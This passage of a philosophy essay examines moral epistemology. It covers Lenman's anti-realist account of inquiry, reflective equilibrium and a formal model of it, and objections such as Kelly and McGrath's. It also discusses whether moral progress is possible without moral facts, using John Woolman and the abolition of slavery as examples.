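In explaining why Ian's thinking improved, Lenman assumes that Mark's distress matters more than whether his reactions are funny, which he admits is a moral claim. He thinks most of moral epistemology, the study of which ways of forming moral beliefs are good, is a branch of ethics. But then the valley's elders can also use their own moral views to define good inquiry. They might say that a good inquirer attends to people's birth and ignores complaints from anyone who earned a low station in an earlier life, and by that standard their schools teach children to inquire very well.

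Part of Lenman's argument does not depend on taking sides. The stronger fighter will probably win whether the quarrel is about slavery or a wallet, so anyone who thinks that *something* about the dispute should affect the verdict has grounds to reject trial by combat, and the elders could agree. The same reasoning counts against believing what the crowd believes when the crowd would have believed the opposite just as readily. Many medieval Europeans did think that God would give victory to whoever was in the right, but then they disagree with us about what God does, not about whether verdicts should depend on the merits of the dispute.

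This argument rules out only the worst methods. It does not help us choose between the reformer, who attends to what the gravediggers suffer, and the elders, who attend to birth. Lenman needs moral claims to make that choice, so the charge of circularity is partly true.

Realists need moral assumptions too. Enoch's answer to the evolutionary dilemma depends on the claim that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is good. Lenman reports that Enoch calls this claim hard to deny, and replies that creatures who evolved to value survival would be bound to find it hard to deny. Ronald Dworkin, who believed in objective moral truth, accepted that we are always guilty of "a kind of circularity", because people can test their moral convictions only by using other moral convictions.

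A realist might answer that all inquiry is circular in this way. Kelley's discussion starts from the idea that justification has to stop somewhere, with basic methods that people use without first having a justification for them. Scientists who check their instruments by looking at them still rely on their eyes. But a badly designed bridge may fall down however much its designers trust their methods, and ethics has no check that works quite so well. The nearest equivalents are the regrets and complaints that, on Dewey's view, count against a rule, and people have to decide which of them to take seriously. This is true whether or not there are independent moral facts, so circularity is not a good reason to prefer realism.

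A related worry is that if good inquiry is just morally admirable inquiry, nobody could say that a method was informative but morally wrong. Geoff Sayre-McCord suggested this problem to Lenman, who discusses the example of slum tourism. Visiting a slum to look at the inhabitants might teach a tourist much of what is bad about extreme poverty and still be an offensive way to learn it. Lenman thinks a quasi-realist can say this once she has earned the right to speak of moral truths that the tourist comes to understand. That is fair, but it makes his view of method depend on quasi-realists earning that right elsewhere.

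### Learning facts and changing values

In Lenman's story, Ian both finds out how Mark feels and starts to care about it. The table separates these two changes using three versions of the story, and shows how each theory could explain why the fifteen-year-old is right to be ashamed.

| What changes | Realist | Expressivist | Street's constructivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian thought Mark was enjoying the joke, and learns that he was miserable | Ian corrects a factual mistake | The same | The same |
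| Ian knew, but he already thought it cruel when older boys did this to him, and now sees that the cases are alike | Ian corrects an inconsistency and gets closer to the moral truth | Ian brings his attitudes into line, and we approve | Ian finds out what his own values already implied |
| Ian knew, and nothing else that he valued counted against it, but he begins to care | Ian recognises a reason that he had all along | Ian's attitudes change, and we approve | Ian's values change, and his reasons change with them |

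The theories agree about the first version, which covers much of what people call moral learning. The slave-owner's views about race, for instance, probably include many false beliefs about what enslaved people can do and feel. The second version also poses little problem, since people can notice that they are making exceptions for themselves even if there are no independent moral facts.

Street and the expressivist differ on the third version. Street has to say that the younger Ian made no mistake about his own reasons, which is the problem of the coherent Caligula on a smaller scale. An expressivist can say that Mark's misery was a reason for Ian to stop even before he cared, because she is applying her own standards to Ian at thirteen. In that sense she can agree with the realist that he learned something.

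The realist will say that the expressivist has only borrowed the word. He thinks Ian's new attitude matches a fact, while she thinks it matches attitudes she happens to have. But on Enoch's version of realism, the fact did not cause the change. Ian changed because he grew up, or because somebody he admired was kind to Mark, and the expressivist would mention the same causes. The realist can add only that these causes happened to move Ian in the right direction.

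Suppose that at seventeen Ian changes again. He knows as much as ever about how Mark felt, but he has decided that his remorse was childish and that the strong needn't care about the weak. He regards this as growing up. Realists and expressivists will both say that he has got worse. If he asks how they can tell that he learned something at fifteen and lost it at seventeen, both will have to start from their own conviction that Mark's misery matters.

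## What does reflective equilibrium achieve if it does not track facts?

Anyone who thinks that Ian was right at fifteen and wrong at seventeen has to rely on other moral convictions to support that judgment. Reflective equilibrium is a method for doing this carefully, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Realists can hope that it brings people closer to the moral facts. Anti-realists also use it, but they need a different account of what it achieves.

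Nelson Goodman described the basic idea in 1955, while asking what justifies the rules of logic. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) explain in *Reflective Equilibrium*, he thought we can only test the rules against the inferences we are willing to make, and the inferences against the rules. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted this was circular, but thought the resulting agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed.

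John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used it mainly to test a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their talents or social position. If the principles they would choose clash with our firm convictions about justice, we can change either the convictions or the description of the choice.

### The method step by step

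There are many versions of the method. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give a scheme that generates 256 of them, but most include roughly these steps:

1. **Filter.** Collect moral judgements, whether about single cases or more general matters, and set aside those made without confidence, in ignorance, in fear or anger, or with something to gain. Rawls called the rest considered judgements.
2. **Propose.** Look for principles that would account for these judgements.
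3. **Compare.** Find the places where principles and judgements conflict.
4. **Revise.** Change whichever side seems weaker. Rawls treated even the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust as only a provisional fixed point.
5. **Widen.** Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from philosophy, psychology and the social sciences.
6. **Repeat** until everything fits together.

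The equilibrium is narrow if people only tidy up their initial judgements, and wide if they also take the fifth step. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, so in practice a wide equilibrium is an ideal to approach.

Norman Daniels developed the wide version in 1979. One background theory he discussed concerns what a person is. Rawls assumed that people are fundamentally separate, so that a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought that the boundaries between people matter less, which makes it easier to accept utilitarian principles that let one person's gain outweigh another's loss. Daniels added that a background theory should have some independent support. If someone believes a theory of the person only because it implies the principles of justice she already favours, it gives those principles no extra support.

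Realists and anti-realists can both use the filter in the first step, but for different reasons. A realist sets aside a frightened person's judgement because fear makes it less likely to be true. Lenman sets it aside because it may not be stable, and he would let it back in if the person still stood by it after calming down.

He applies the same test to what people learn about the origins of their judgements. Most of us can learn that evolution helped to make us care about children and still care just as much. But someone who feels that it is faintly immoral to cycle to work often might learn that a hypnotist has trained them to feel disgust at the word "often". They would surely then drop the judgement, or at least stop endorsing it.

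### Organs and trolleys

Lenman's example is a person who finds utilitarianism very plausible but thinks it is never acceptable to kill someone for their organs. Suppose a surgeon has five dying patients, each needing a different organ, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save them all. Utilitarianism seems to imply that the surgeon should kill the visitor.

In the first round, she can try to show that the conflict is only apparent. People would avoid hospitals that did such things, so the practice might not save lives in the end. But then she imagines that nobody will ever find out, and she still thinks the killing is wrong. She replaces the principle that one should always do whatever saves the most lives with the principle that one should never kill a person to save others.

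In the second round, she considers a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. She thinks diverting it is acceptable, but her new principle forbids this. Lenman says if she can't give a principled reason for treating the cases differently, she is under pressure to revise something. She suggests that the trolley is already a threat to somebody and the bystander only moves it, while the surgeon attacks a man who was in no danger. Her third principle is that one should not kill to save others, except by diverting an existing threat towards fewer people.

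This principle fits both judgements, as well as her view that it would be wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. But psychology gives her grounds for doubting that view. Experimenters found in 2001 that cases like the footbridge produce more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than the original trolley case does. Peter Singer argued that humans evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters, and that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order in which professional philosophers read such cases affected their judgements, even among experts on the cases.

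She could trust these judgements less and return to utilitarianism, or she could say that she knows where her reaction comes from and endorses it anyway, as most people do with their love of children. The steps of the method do not settle which response is better.

### A formal model

Philosophers have often described the method so vaguely that it is hard to say what it would lead to. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, offer a mathematical model that a computer can run. It represents a person's position by a set of commitments, C, and a theory, T, and gives the position a score:

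Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

*Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and falls less when the theory implies something the person has not accepted. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness* falls when the person drops or reverses one of her initial commitments, but not when she adds new ones. Each measure has a maximum of 1, and the three weights, written α, add up to 1.

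The person starts with some commitments and picks the theory that gives the highest score. She then keeps that theory and changes her commitments to raise the score further. She alternates between these two steps until neither raises the score. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops. In what they call a full equilibrium, the score is as high as it can be and the theory implies exactly what the person believes.

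To put the organ and trolley example into the model, we reduce it to five sentences, the three principles and the two verdicts. She starts with a commitment to saving the most lives, one against harvesting organs and one in favour of diverting the trolley. The scores below use the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' examples (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness). For the last column, we add a sixth sentence, that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, and include it in her starting commitments.

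| Principle she ends with | Starting commitments she gives up | Score | Score with the footbridge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do what saves the most lives | Her verdict on organs (and on the footbridge) | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Never kill to save others | Saving the most lives, and her verdict on the trolley | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Never kill to save others, except by diverting a threat | Saving the most lives | 0.996 | 0.997 |

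With two verdicts, the first and third positions tie, and the program would choose between them at random. One more verdict about a case would put the third ahead. The scores differ only slightly because all three positions are perfectly coherent, so each would score 1 if faithfulness had no weight.

A utilitarian could fairly object that the model counts a principle with an exception as one principle, so it treats the third as no more complicated than the first. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that being systematic involves more than having few principles. Their model also leaves out how firmly a person holds each commitment, although they say this would be easy to add.

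### Do people who follow the method agree?

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points, using seven sentences and their negations. In 95% of cases it ended at the highest possible score, and 75% of those results were full equilibria. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. One of their four worked examples had two equally good end points, as did the first version of the trolley example.

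These figures may not generalize to other set-ups. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the original model with three variants and finds that the results depend heavily on the weights and starting conditions. All four models did well at removing inconsistencies, but the share of full equilibria was rather low.

A high score also doesn't mean that two people will end up with the same view. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) study this in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* with a different model, in which ten people consider cases one at a time. Each person has a rule, which consists of a central case and a limit on how much another case can differ from it and still count as similar. When the rule conflicts with an intuition, the person can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, or change the rule or the limit.

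When the ten started with different rules, they usually finished with close to ten different equilibria. They converged more when they all started with the same rule, but could still drift apart because each choice about how to resolve a conflict affected later ones. Having more intuitions increased this drift because it gave them more conflicts to resolve. They reliably reached a shared equilibrium only when they had a great deal in common, including the order in which they considered the cases and how they tended to resolve conflicts.

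The ten people in the model never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that real communities that reach agreement probably do so partly through interaction. That is plausible, but the model can't show whether the interaction would consist of good arguments or pressure to conform.

### Why be faithful to one's starting judgements?

The example shows that much can depend on faithfulness even when its weight is small. Beisbart and colleagues mention two reasons for including it. The starting commitments may have some credibility of their own, which they pass on to the conclusions. They also determine what the theory is about, so someone who replaced all her views about justice with a neater set might no longer have a theory of justice. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, similarly argue that equilibrium requires more than a coherent position.

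Realists need the first reason, because if the starting judgements are no better than guesses about the moral facts, making them consistent produces a consistent set of guesses. Anyone can use the second reason, but it is fairly weak, since a person can change her mind about almost everything to do with justice without changing the subject.

A third reason anti-realists can give is that the judgements are the inquirer's own. Lenman says that if coherence were all that mattered, it might be sensible to achieve it by becoming everything we now loathe. Someone who wants to live in a way she can endorse has no use for a perfectly coherent outlook she finds repulsive.

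This third reason supports a slightly different kind of faithfulness from the one in the model, which measures how far a person has moved from where she *began*. Suppose the elder brother starts out believing that daughters owe their parents more care than sons do, but after a year of sharing the nights he no longer feels any pull towards this belief. A realist might still count it as weak evidence, as a scientist might keep an old observation on file. For an anti-realist, he seems to have no reason to stay faithful to it, because it is no longer his. He should instead be faithful to whatever he still cares about when he considers giving up the old belief.

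Philosophers who favour reflective equilibrium disagree about how much weight to give initial commitments. Catherine Elgin thinks they deserve some presumption in their favour. Michael DePaul gives them no priority, and allows for a kind of moral conversion in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and ends up with very different beliefs.

### Kelly and McGrath's objection

In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath conclude that reflective equilibrium is not enough. They first argue that the moral views people reach by this method depend on the views they start with. Lenman accepts this, because he thinks it could be false only if logic and consistency alone could settle morality for everyone, and he does not believe they can.

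Kelly and McGrath then argue that, because of this dependence, the method is credible only if its starting judgements are already credible. There must therefore be a way other than reflective equilibrium to tell which judgements are credible. But if people have another way to make contact with moral reality, it is unclear why they still need reflective equilibrium.

Their most disturbing case is a man who believes that killing people at random is morally required. He is calm, confident and well informed, and has nothing to gain, so his belief meets all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement. If the rest of his beliefs fit it, he may already be in equilibrium. In the formal model, he could score perfectly without revising anything.

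The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several replies. One is that nobody should exclude such judgements in advance, because the reasons for excluding them are part of what inquirers are trying to work out. Another is that a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism could follow the usual procedures and still reach unreasonable conclusions, and nobody would blame science for that. Scanlon adds that we can accept that someone searched for equilibrium conscientiously without accepting his conclusions as justified.

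The first two replies help a little, but Scanlon's concedes a lot. If two people can follow the method equally well and only one of them is justified, justification must depend on something besides the method, which is more or less Kelly and McGrath's point.

### Lenman's reply

Kelly and McGrath borrow Scanlon's distinction between two interpretations of reflective equilibrium. People use the method to find out what they already think on the descriptive interpretation, and to work out what to believe on the deliberative one. Kelly and McGrath choose the deliberative interpretation, and take it to mean finding out the truth about morality.

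Lenman finds this distinction unclear. Suppose the sister asks which moral outlook she could be happy to live by after long and careful reflection. She is asking about herself and also deliberating about how to live, so she does not have to choose between describing her values and discovering a moral reality independent of them.

Lenman bases his reply on Williams's remark that our intuitions are supposed to be *ours*. People looking for shared terms don't first have to show that their judgements match something else. Lenman concludes that the objection may amount only to the familiar point that robust realists have trouble explaining moral knowledge, and that reflective equilibrium will not solve that problem for them.

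This seems right about the argument as Kelly and McGrath state it, because it assumes that inquirers are after independent truths. But inquirers' starting judgements can still be defective in other ways. If the sister, afraid of a quarrel, says she doesn't mind moving in with her mother, and her brothers conclude that she can live with it, their agreement will rest on a mistake about her.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä reach a partly similar view without relying on anti-realism. They think reflective equilibrium is a method of inquiry, and plausibly the best one available for understanding moral questions and being able to justify one's convictions to others. They suggest that it may be best not to treat it as a source of evidence that moral beliefs are true.

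### Does the monstrous case still matter?

If the goal of reflective equilibrium is self-understanding, the man who believes in random killing has achieved it, as Street's coherent Caligula has. This result is unwelcome but hardly surprising, because self-understanding shows a person what his values are, even when they are monstrous.

If the goal is a set of shared rules, he fails by Lenman's standard, as Caligula does, and others need to treat his conviction only as a danger to guard against. On this view, one monstrous person does not show that the method is flawed.

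A harder case is a monstrous community, such as a town where a lottery picks one resident each year to be killed and everyone, including those picked, accepts the rule as right. The residents' judgements are their own and fit together. We can condemn the town by our own standards, and Lenman would do so, but the residents could follow every step of the method and find nothing to correct.

Realism may not help the town's residents. A realist who grew up there would start from the same judgements, take the same steps, and conclude that the duty to hold the lottery was an independent moral fact. Realists outside the town can say that the residents have bad evidence, while anti-realists have to say that the residents reason well from cruel values. The realist explanation is closer to how we usually talk about mistakes, but neither explanation gives the residents a way to find out that they are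 wrong.

The case should therefore still worry an anti-realist, because it shows that coherent, shared values can be terrible. It doesn't show that the method needs a separate source of moral knowledge, but it does mean that people who care about avoiding cruelty have to look for it directly and can't assume that consistency will expose it.

Most people with bad values are also much less consistent than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers someone on the far right who sees some appeal in equality and liberty but has little confidence in these judgements. Rawls's filter would exclude them at the start, before he could discover how many of his other beliefs support them. Anti-realists have a particular reason to object, since his hesitant judgements are also his own. It seems better to include such judgements and see which of them last.

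### Is the method too conservative?

Richard Brandt and others have complained that people who use reflective equilibrium end up too close to where they began. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on how much weight people give to faithfulness to their initial commitments. That is correct, but it doesn't settle how much weight they should give it, which depends on their goal.

If the goal is truth, staying faithful to the starting judgements is a fault whenever they are unreliable, and critics suspect that many of them are prejudices. A realist can give faithfulness less weight, but as the trolley example shows, there may then be several coherent positions and no way to choose among them. Realists who lack an independent test of their starting judgements therefore risk either preserving false ones or being unable to settle on one position.

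If the goal of reflective equilibrium is self-understanding, keeping some of one's existing views is part of describing one's values accurately. A person who tried to learn what she values but ended up with somebody else's outlook would have failed. But she might also mistake an old habit for something she cares about. DePaul's converts may have understood themselves better after they changed their views than before.

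Lenman accepts the criticism that reflective equilibrium is, in one sense, conservative if its goal is shared rules, because people join a long-running moral conversation and can't reopen all of it at once.

Lenman says that this should not trouble us, but it probably should a little. People have not had an equal part in the conversation that inquirers join. In the valley with two castes, the elders have had most of the say about which judgements people grow up with, and their schools have shaped even what the gravediggers find obvious. An inquirer who gave those judgements heavy weight would unintentionally protect the elders' position. Lenman's demand that people engage sympathetically with those whose experience is very different from their own offers some protection, and he thinks novels may teach this as well as philosophy does. But this protection comes from the people involved and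 how they treat one another, and it would do little good if they still gave the inherited judgements as much weight as before.

### What if there is more than one equilibrium?

In Kauppinen and Hirvelä's main example, one person could reach either of two equilibria. Oona believes that hard work deserves a reward, that the state should generally respect people's economic choices, and that it should tax people to provide a good life for everyone. She also believes that determinism is true and that nobody is really responsible for anything. She could adopt a roughly utilitarian principle and give up her first two beliefs, which fit badly with determinism anyway. Instead she adopts a principle close to Rawls's and says that hard work *entitles* people to a reward even if they don't strictly deserve it. She does this partly because she trusts her ethics more than her metaphysics. If she had trusted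 them equally, she might have chosen the utilitarian principle.

If reflective equilibrium leads two people to conflicting theories of justice, a realist has a problem, because the theories can't both be true. Scanlon advises people who disagree to trace where their reasoning diverged and ask whether they would now make the same choice again. If they find no mistake on either side, he is willing to say that both views are equally justified. A realist can accept that, since people may have equally good evidence for a truth and a falsehood. But the realist wanted the method to identify the true view, and in this case it hasn't.

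If Oona seeks self-understanding, it doesn't matter if her neighbour reaches a different conclusion, but it does matter if she could reach either of two conclusions herself. There may then be no fact about which principle her values support, and Street would presumably have to say that her reasons are indeterminate. Oona can still choose one principle, and she may come to care more about it after living with it for a while. In that case she has partly discovered what her values are and partly decided it.

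The number of equilibria is a practical problem for people who need shared rules, but usually a smaller one than it appears. The siblings can agree on a rota without agreeing on a moral theory. In his later work, Rawls similarly thought that utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers could each support the same political principles for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. If the siblings' considered views don't overlap in this way, the method gives them no way to choose a rota, and they may have to bargain, vote or take turns.

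Sem de Maagt argued in 2017 that this lack of a single answer undermines the method's claim to objectivity, because it is hard to see how a method that can lead careful people to conflicting conclusions could objectively justify any of them. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe his alternative as a transcendental argument, which tries to derive moral conclusions from the possibility of being a rational agent. Korsgaard gives this kind of argument for valuing humanity.

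Anti-realists such as Lenman can mostly concede the point. They can't promise that everyone who reasons well will reach the same morality, even with reflective equilibrium. If de Maagt's alternative worked, both anti-realists and realists could show that the man who believes in random killing is making a mistake in reasoning, which they can't do now. But it needs a transcendental argument that does not assume a moral premise, and many philosophers doubt that Korsgaard has one.

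Without such an argument, the method may still provide a more modest kind of objectivity. The elder brother has to apply his view to cases that are inconvenient for him, take account of the facts about his mother, and change the view if he can't explain an exception. He can't defend it merely by saying that it is his. Later in his career, Rawls claimed only an objectivity suited to limited political purposes. That may be all people need to live together, though it can't prove the elders of the valley wrong.

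### What the problem-solving view would change

On Dewey's view, a principle that fits everything its supporters believe is still a hypothesis, because they have not lived by it. Someone who accepts this would change reflective equilibrium in two ways.

First, inquirers can count the results of living by a rule as evidence. An equal division of the nights may fit all the siblings' considered judgements at first, but after a month of following the rota they may form new judgements that it doesn't fit, and they would then no longer be in equilibrium.

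The formal model can't easily represent this, because it contains every relevant sentence from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model comes closer, because it keeps adding new cases. They have thought experiments in mind, but the results of a trial could be added in the same way. A thought experiment, however, contains only what its author put into it. In the organ case, the author stipulates that the surgeon will succeed and that nobody will find out. A committee writing rules for real transplants could assume neither, and would learn more from how patients and their families had responded to earlier rules.

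Defenders of wide equilibrium may correctly reply that the method already allows for all this. Rawls took care to fit his principles to what was known about psychology and economics, and Scanlon thinks the method is open to every kind of consideration. Singer objects that a method that can absorb any criticism is close to empty. The problem-solving view is stricter on one point, because it counts an agreement that nobody has tried out as unfinished, however coherent it is.

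The second change concerns whose views count. In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls said that for his purposes only the views of the reader and the author counted. Some political philosophers have since considered other people's views too. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, for example, interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Alice Baderin recommends using the public's judgements about particular cases, partly because philosophers' judgements about cases are seldom independent of the principles they favour. She doesn't recommend using the public's theories, partly because many people don't have any.

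On Baderin's proposal, the philosopher still does the adjusting, and the public only supplies judgements. That may be reasonable for someone writing a book about justice. It is less suitable for people deciding on a rule they will have to follow, since each may need to change their mind as well as be heard. The sister should be able to question her brothers' principle, and they should be able to question her judgement that it treats her unfairly.

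Some people affected can't take part in this way. If the siblings' mother had severe dementia, she could not propose a principle or revise a judgement. Her children could still see whether she slept better, ate more or cried less under one arrangement than another, so the first change would partly make up for the limits of the second. But they would have to decide for themselves how much her distress should count against the sister's evenings.

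## Can there be moral progress without facts to approach?

Most people would call it progress that families like the siblings' no longer leave a parent's care to daughters by default. People fifty years from now may pity the siblings and see their own values as progress too, whatever those values are. According to Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), the philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks such judgements usually show progress only in an "empty backward-looking sense", because we prefer our present values to our past ones simply because they are ours.

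Hindsight can make random changes in norms look like moral progress. Suppose a society has ten norms, each of which answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether daughters owe their parents more care than sons do. In each generation, every norm has a one in ten chance of reversing for no reason. On average, people alive today will agree with 90% of the norms from one generation back, 82% from two back, 66% from five back and 55% from ten back. Tossing a coin for each norm would give 50%. To these people, history will look like steady progress from near-chance accuracy to the right answers, although the norms have not improved.

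Their ancestors could draw the opposite conclusion. If people ten generations ago could have watched what followed, they would have agreed less with each new generation, and would probably have called the change decay.

Pure drift would leave other traces, however. Over ten generations, about 65% of the norms would reverse at least once, and about four in ten of those would reverse more than once, so a historian would find many norms that changed and then changed back. Societies with no contact would not grow more alike. Two that started with the same ten norms would agree on only about 55% of them after five generations. So if real norms have mostly changed in one direction and stayed changed, or if separate societies have come to agree, something besides drift was a cause. That cause need not have been moral truth, since norms that spread by conquest or television would also make societies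 more alike.

### What could distinguish progress from drift?

Calling a change progress means judging the old and new practices by the same standard. Albersmeier suggests that this may be why progress seems to need objective facts more than ordinary judgements of right and wrong do. Someone who says she has made moral progress admits that her old standards were mistaken, as well as her actions. Her claim requires a standard that applies to both her earlier and later selves, but that standard need not be independent of what anyone cares about.

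Kitcher judges progress by the problem that people started with. One example is an early law of retaliation, under which a man who killed another man's child paid with the life of his own child. Later laws punished the killer himself. Whatever the ideal punishment may be, the new law spared a child who had done nothing. This is progress *from* a problem, which can happen without progress *to* a goal. Suppose one family solves the problem of caring for a widowed mother by taking turns staying the night, and another by combining three households. Both have made progress from the problem, but if there is a single best arrangement, at most one family has reached it.

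Measuring progress by the problems a society solves also lets Kitcher distinguish progress from drift. Norms that reverse at random are as likely to bring back old problems as to remove them, so a society that keeps overcoming its problems is not merely drifting. Progress is harder to judge when a change solves one problem and worsens another. One rule would count such a change as progress only if no function of morality suffers, but few reforms would qualify. Another would count it whenever some function gains, which would admit almost any reform. Kitcher rejects both rules and leaves people to weigh the gains and losses through deliberation.

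Even some relativists can use a test of this kind. Katharina Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, compares Kitcher with David Wong and David Velleman, who both think moral norms hold only relative to a community. Wong thinks morality helps people cooperate and helps each person order conflicting motives. Velleman thinks it makes people intelligible to one another, since they can live together only if they can more or less interpret what the others are doing. On either view, a community makes progress when its norms serve their function better. An outsider could agree that the norms had improved without wanting to live by them.

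In her earlier thesis, *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress* (2019), Sodoma treats the closing of "hermeneutical gaps", where people lack shared concepts for an experience, as a model case of progress. Until the 1970s, for example, women had no common term for sexual harassment, so they found it hard to explain what was happening to them, even to themselves. Velleman's standard fits this example better than it fits the imaginary valley, where the elders and gravediggers may understand one another perfectly. Albersmeier reports a similar complaint about Kitcher from Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell. If morality's basic function is to remedy altruism failures among human beings, it is hard to see why starting to care about other animals was progress.

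Sodoma prefers functional accounts mainly because they do not require every society to end up with the same morality, since different norms can do the same job equally well. She contrasts them with Kant's philosophy of history, in which republican government spreads from Europe to everyone else, a picture that could help justify colonial rule. Sodoma admits that this history does not refute the idea of convergence, and that people who believe in it may have other grounds for condemning colonialism. But it does show that measuring progress towards a goal risks making those who think they are closest to it feel entitled to push the others.

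Catherine Wilson, who believes in moral truths but rejects moral realism, looks instead at the stories people can tell about a moral change. She compares ethics with science, where supporters of a better theory can show their colleagues why it is better, although no fixed procedure decides the matter. Some moral changes have a convincing story in only one direction. We can describe how people came to let women vote, with each step answering an objection to the last, but it is hard to tell an equally good story about taking the vote away. Other changes have convincing stories in both directions. We can describe grown children moving away from their parents as liberation, and moving back as rediscovering what matters. Wilson thinks moral claims about changes of this second kind are probably neither true nor false.

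This is a better test than asking whether we like the result, because it can reveal that some of our preferences are only preferences. But whether a story seems convincing depends partly on the audience. The valley's elders could give a smooth account of how their schools replaced riots with patience, and Ian, at seventeen, thinks that giving up his remorse was part of growing up. Wilson has to say that these stories leave something out, which is surely right, but we need moral judgement to identify what is missing.

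Quasi-realists openly judge the past by their present standards. This seems to expose them to Prinz's worry, since people whose values had merely drifted would also approve of where they had ended up. But quasi-realists can use present standards without judging the present favourably. Someone who cares about suffering may think the way we now raise chickens is worse than anything our great-grandparents did to them. She may also approve of a change without trusting what caused it. If people came to oppose duelling only because it went out of fashion, she can be glad they did without expecting fashion to improve their values further.

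Prinz offers a more neutral standard. He thinks we can hope for values that are more consistent, more stable and better informed, and none of these qualities is itself moral. As Albersmeier points out, people who hope for moral progress may want more. For example, the valley's elders could make their doctrine more consistent by taking away the last few privileges some gravediggers still have.

Constructivists disagree about how stable the standard is. In *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, Caroline Arruda (2016) argues that they need to explain progress at least as much as realists do. She thinks a constructivist account of progress has to include people becoming better moral agents, who can reach the right judgements and be moved by them. She compares Street's, Korsgaard's and Carla Bagnoli's versions of constructivism and concludes that only Bagnoli's can fully explain this kind of improvement.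 On Bagnoli's constructivism about practical reason, knowing what to do depends on moral sensibility as well as reasoning.

The drift example shows one difficulty for Street. If a person's reasons depend on her own values, the standard for judging her changes as those values drift. She can still make progress by working out what her values imply, but she has no reason to regret losing values that no longer matter to her. Korsgaard could say that a whole society had drifted away from a fixed standard, the value of humanity. But, as with Caligula, she faces the difficulty of showing that everyone who values anything is committed to that standard.

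### John Woolman's change of mind

Philosophers cite the abolition of slavery more often than any other example of moral progress. In the early 1740s, John Woolman was a young shop assistant in New Jersey when his employer sold an enslaved woman and asked him to write the bill of sale. The buyer was an elderly fellow Quaker. Woolman wrote the bill, but he was troubled while writing it and unhappy with himself afterwards. Over the following months he thought about it, talked to other Quakers, and argued with people who used the Bible to defend slavery.

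He later refused to write such documents. He spent years travelling through the colonies to visit Quakers who owned slaves, and published essays against slavery in 1754 and 1762. In 1758 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia agreed that members who bought or sold slaves could not take part in its business. In 1776, four years after Woolman's death, it told members to free their slaves or leave.

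Kitcher sees nothing in this story that resembles Röntgen's discovery of X-rays. He notes that Woolman's journal contains no graphic descriptions of cruelty and that no enslaved person emerges in it as an individual. Kitcher thinks Woolman noticed that selling a person could be seen as an altruism failure, while his neighbours did not think that ignoring a slave's wishes counted as one. Woolman's achievement was to start a conversation about this and keep it going for the rest of his life.

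Kitcher says that Woolman became sure slavery was wrong only after these discussions. But Woolman writes in his journal that he told his employer and the buyer on the spot that he believed slave-keeping to be inconsistent with the Christian religion. This sounds more like sudden insight than Kitcher allows, although Woolman began the journal more than ten years later and may have remembered himself as surer than he was. Even if he remembered correctly, he said that slavery was inconsistent with something he already believed. An expressivist or a constructivist can explain that as easily as a realist can.

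Others had noticed the inconsistency before Woolman. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested to their fellow Quakers that slavery broke the rule of treating others as we would like them to treat us. The Quaker meetings passed the protest from one to another and then set it aside. Half a century later, Quakers in Philadelphia disowned Benjamin Lay, who had denounced slave-owners among them. The argument was therefore available before Woolman was born, and the main change was in how people received it. This supports Kitcher's emphasis on conversation, though a realist can reply that people had long been able to see the truth and had preferred not to.

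### What did enslaved people contribute?

Woolman does not name the woman he helped to sell. She presumably knew, without a conversation among Quakers, that something was wrong with selling her. Kitcher asks how one man could have detected what thousands around him had missed, but this question applies only to free people. Kitcher recognises that the conversation Woolman started was flawed because it excluded the enslaved people it was about.

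Enslaved people also made arguments to those in power. In 1777 a group of black petitioners told the Massachusetts legislature that they had a natural right to freedom, and that every principle behind the Americans' quarrel with Britain strongly supported their case. They appealed to a standard their audience had just gone to war for, much as the feminists Radcliffe Richards describes did two centuries later.

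Others acted without waiting for agreement. In 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, began a revolt that its planters could not put down. French officials there declared slavery over in 1793, and the government in Paris abolished it in all French colonies the next year. Napoleon restored it in Guadeloupe in 1802 but failed to reconquer Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. In Jamaica, tens of thousands joined an uprising at the end of 1831. The British Parliament passed its abolition act in 1833. It paid the owners £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union army. In 1935 W. E. B. Du Bois called this a general strike.

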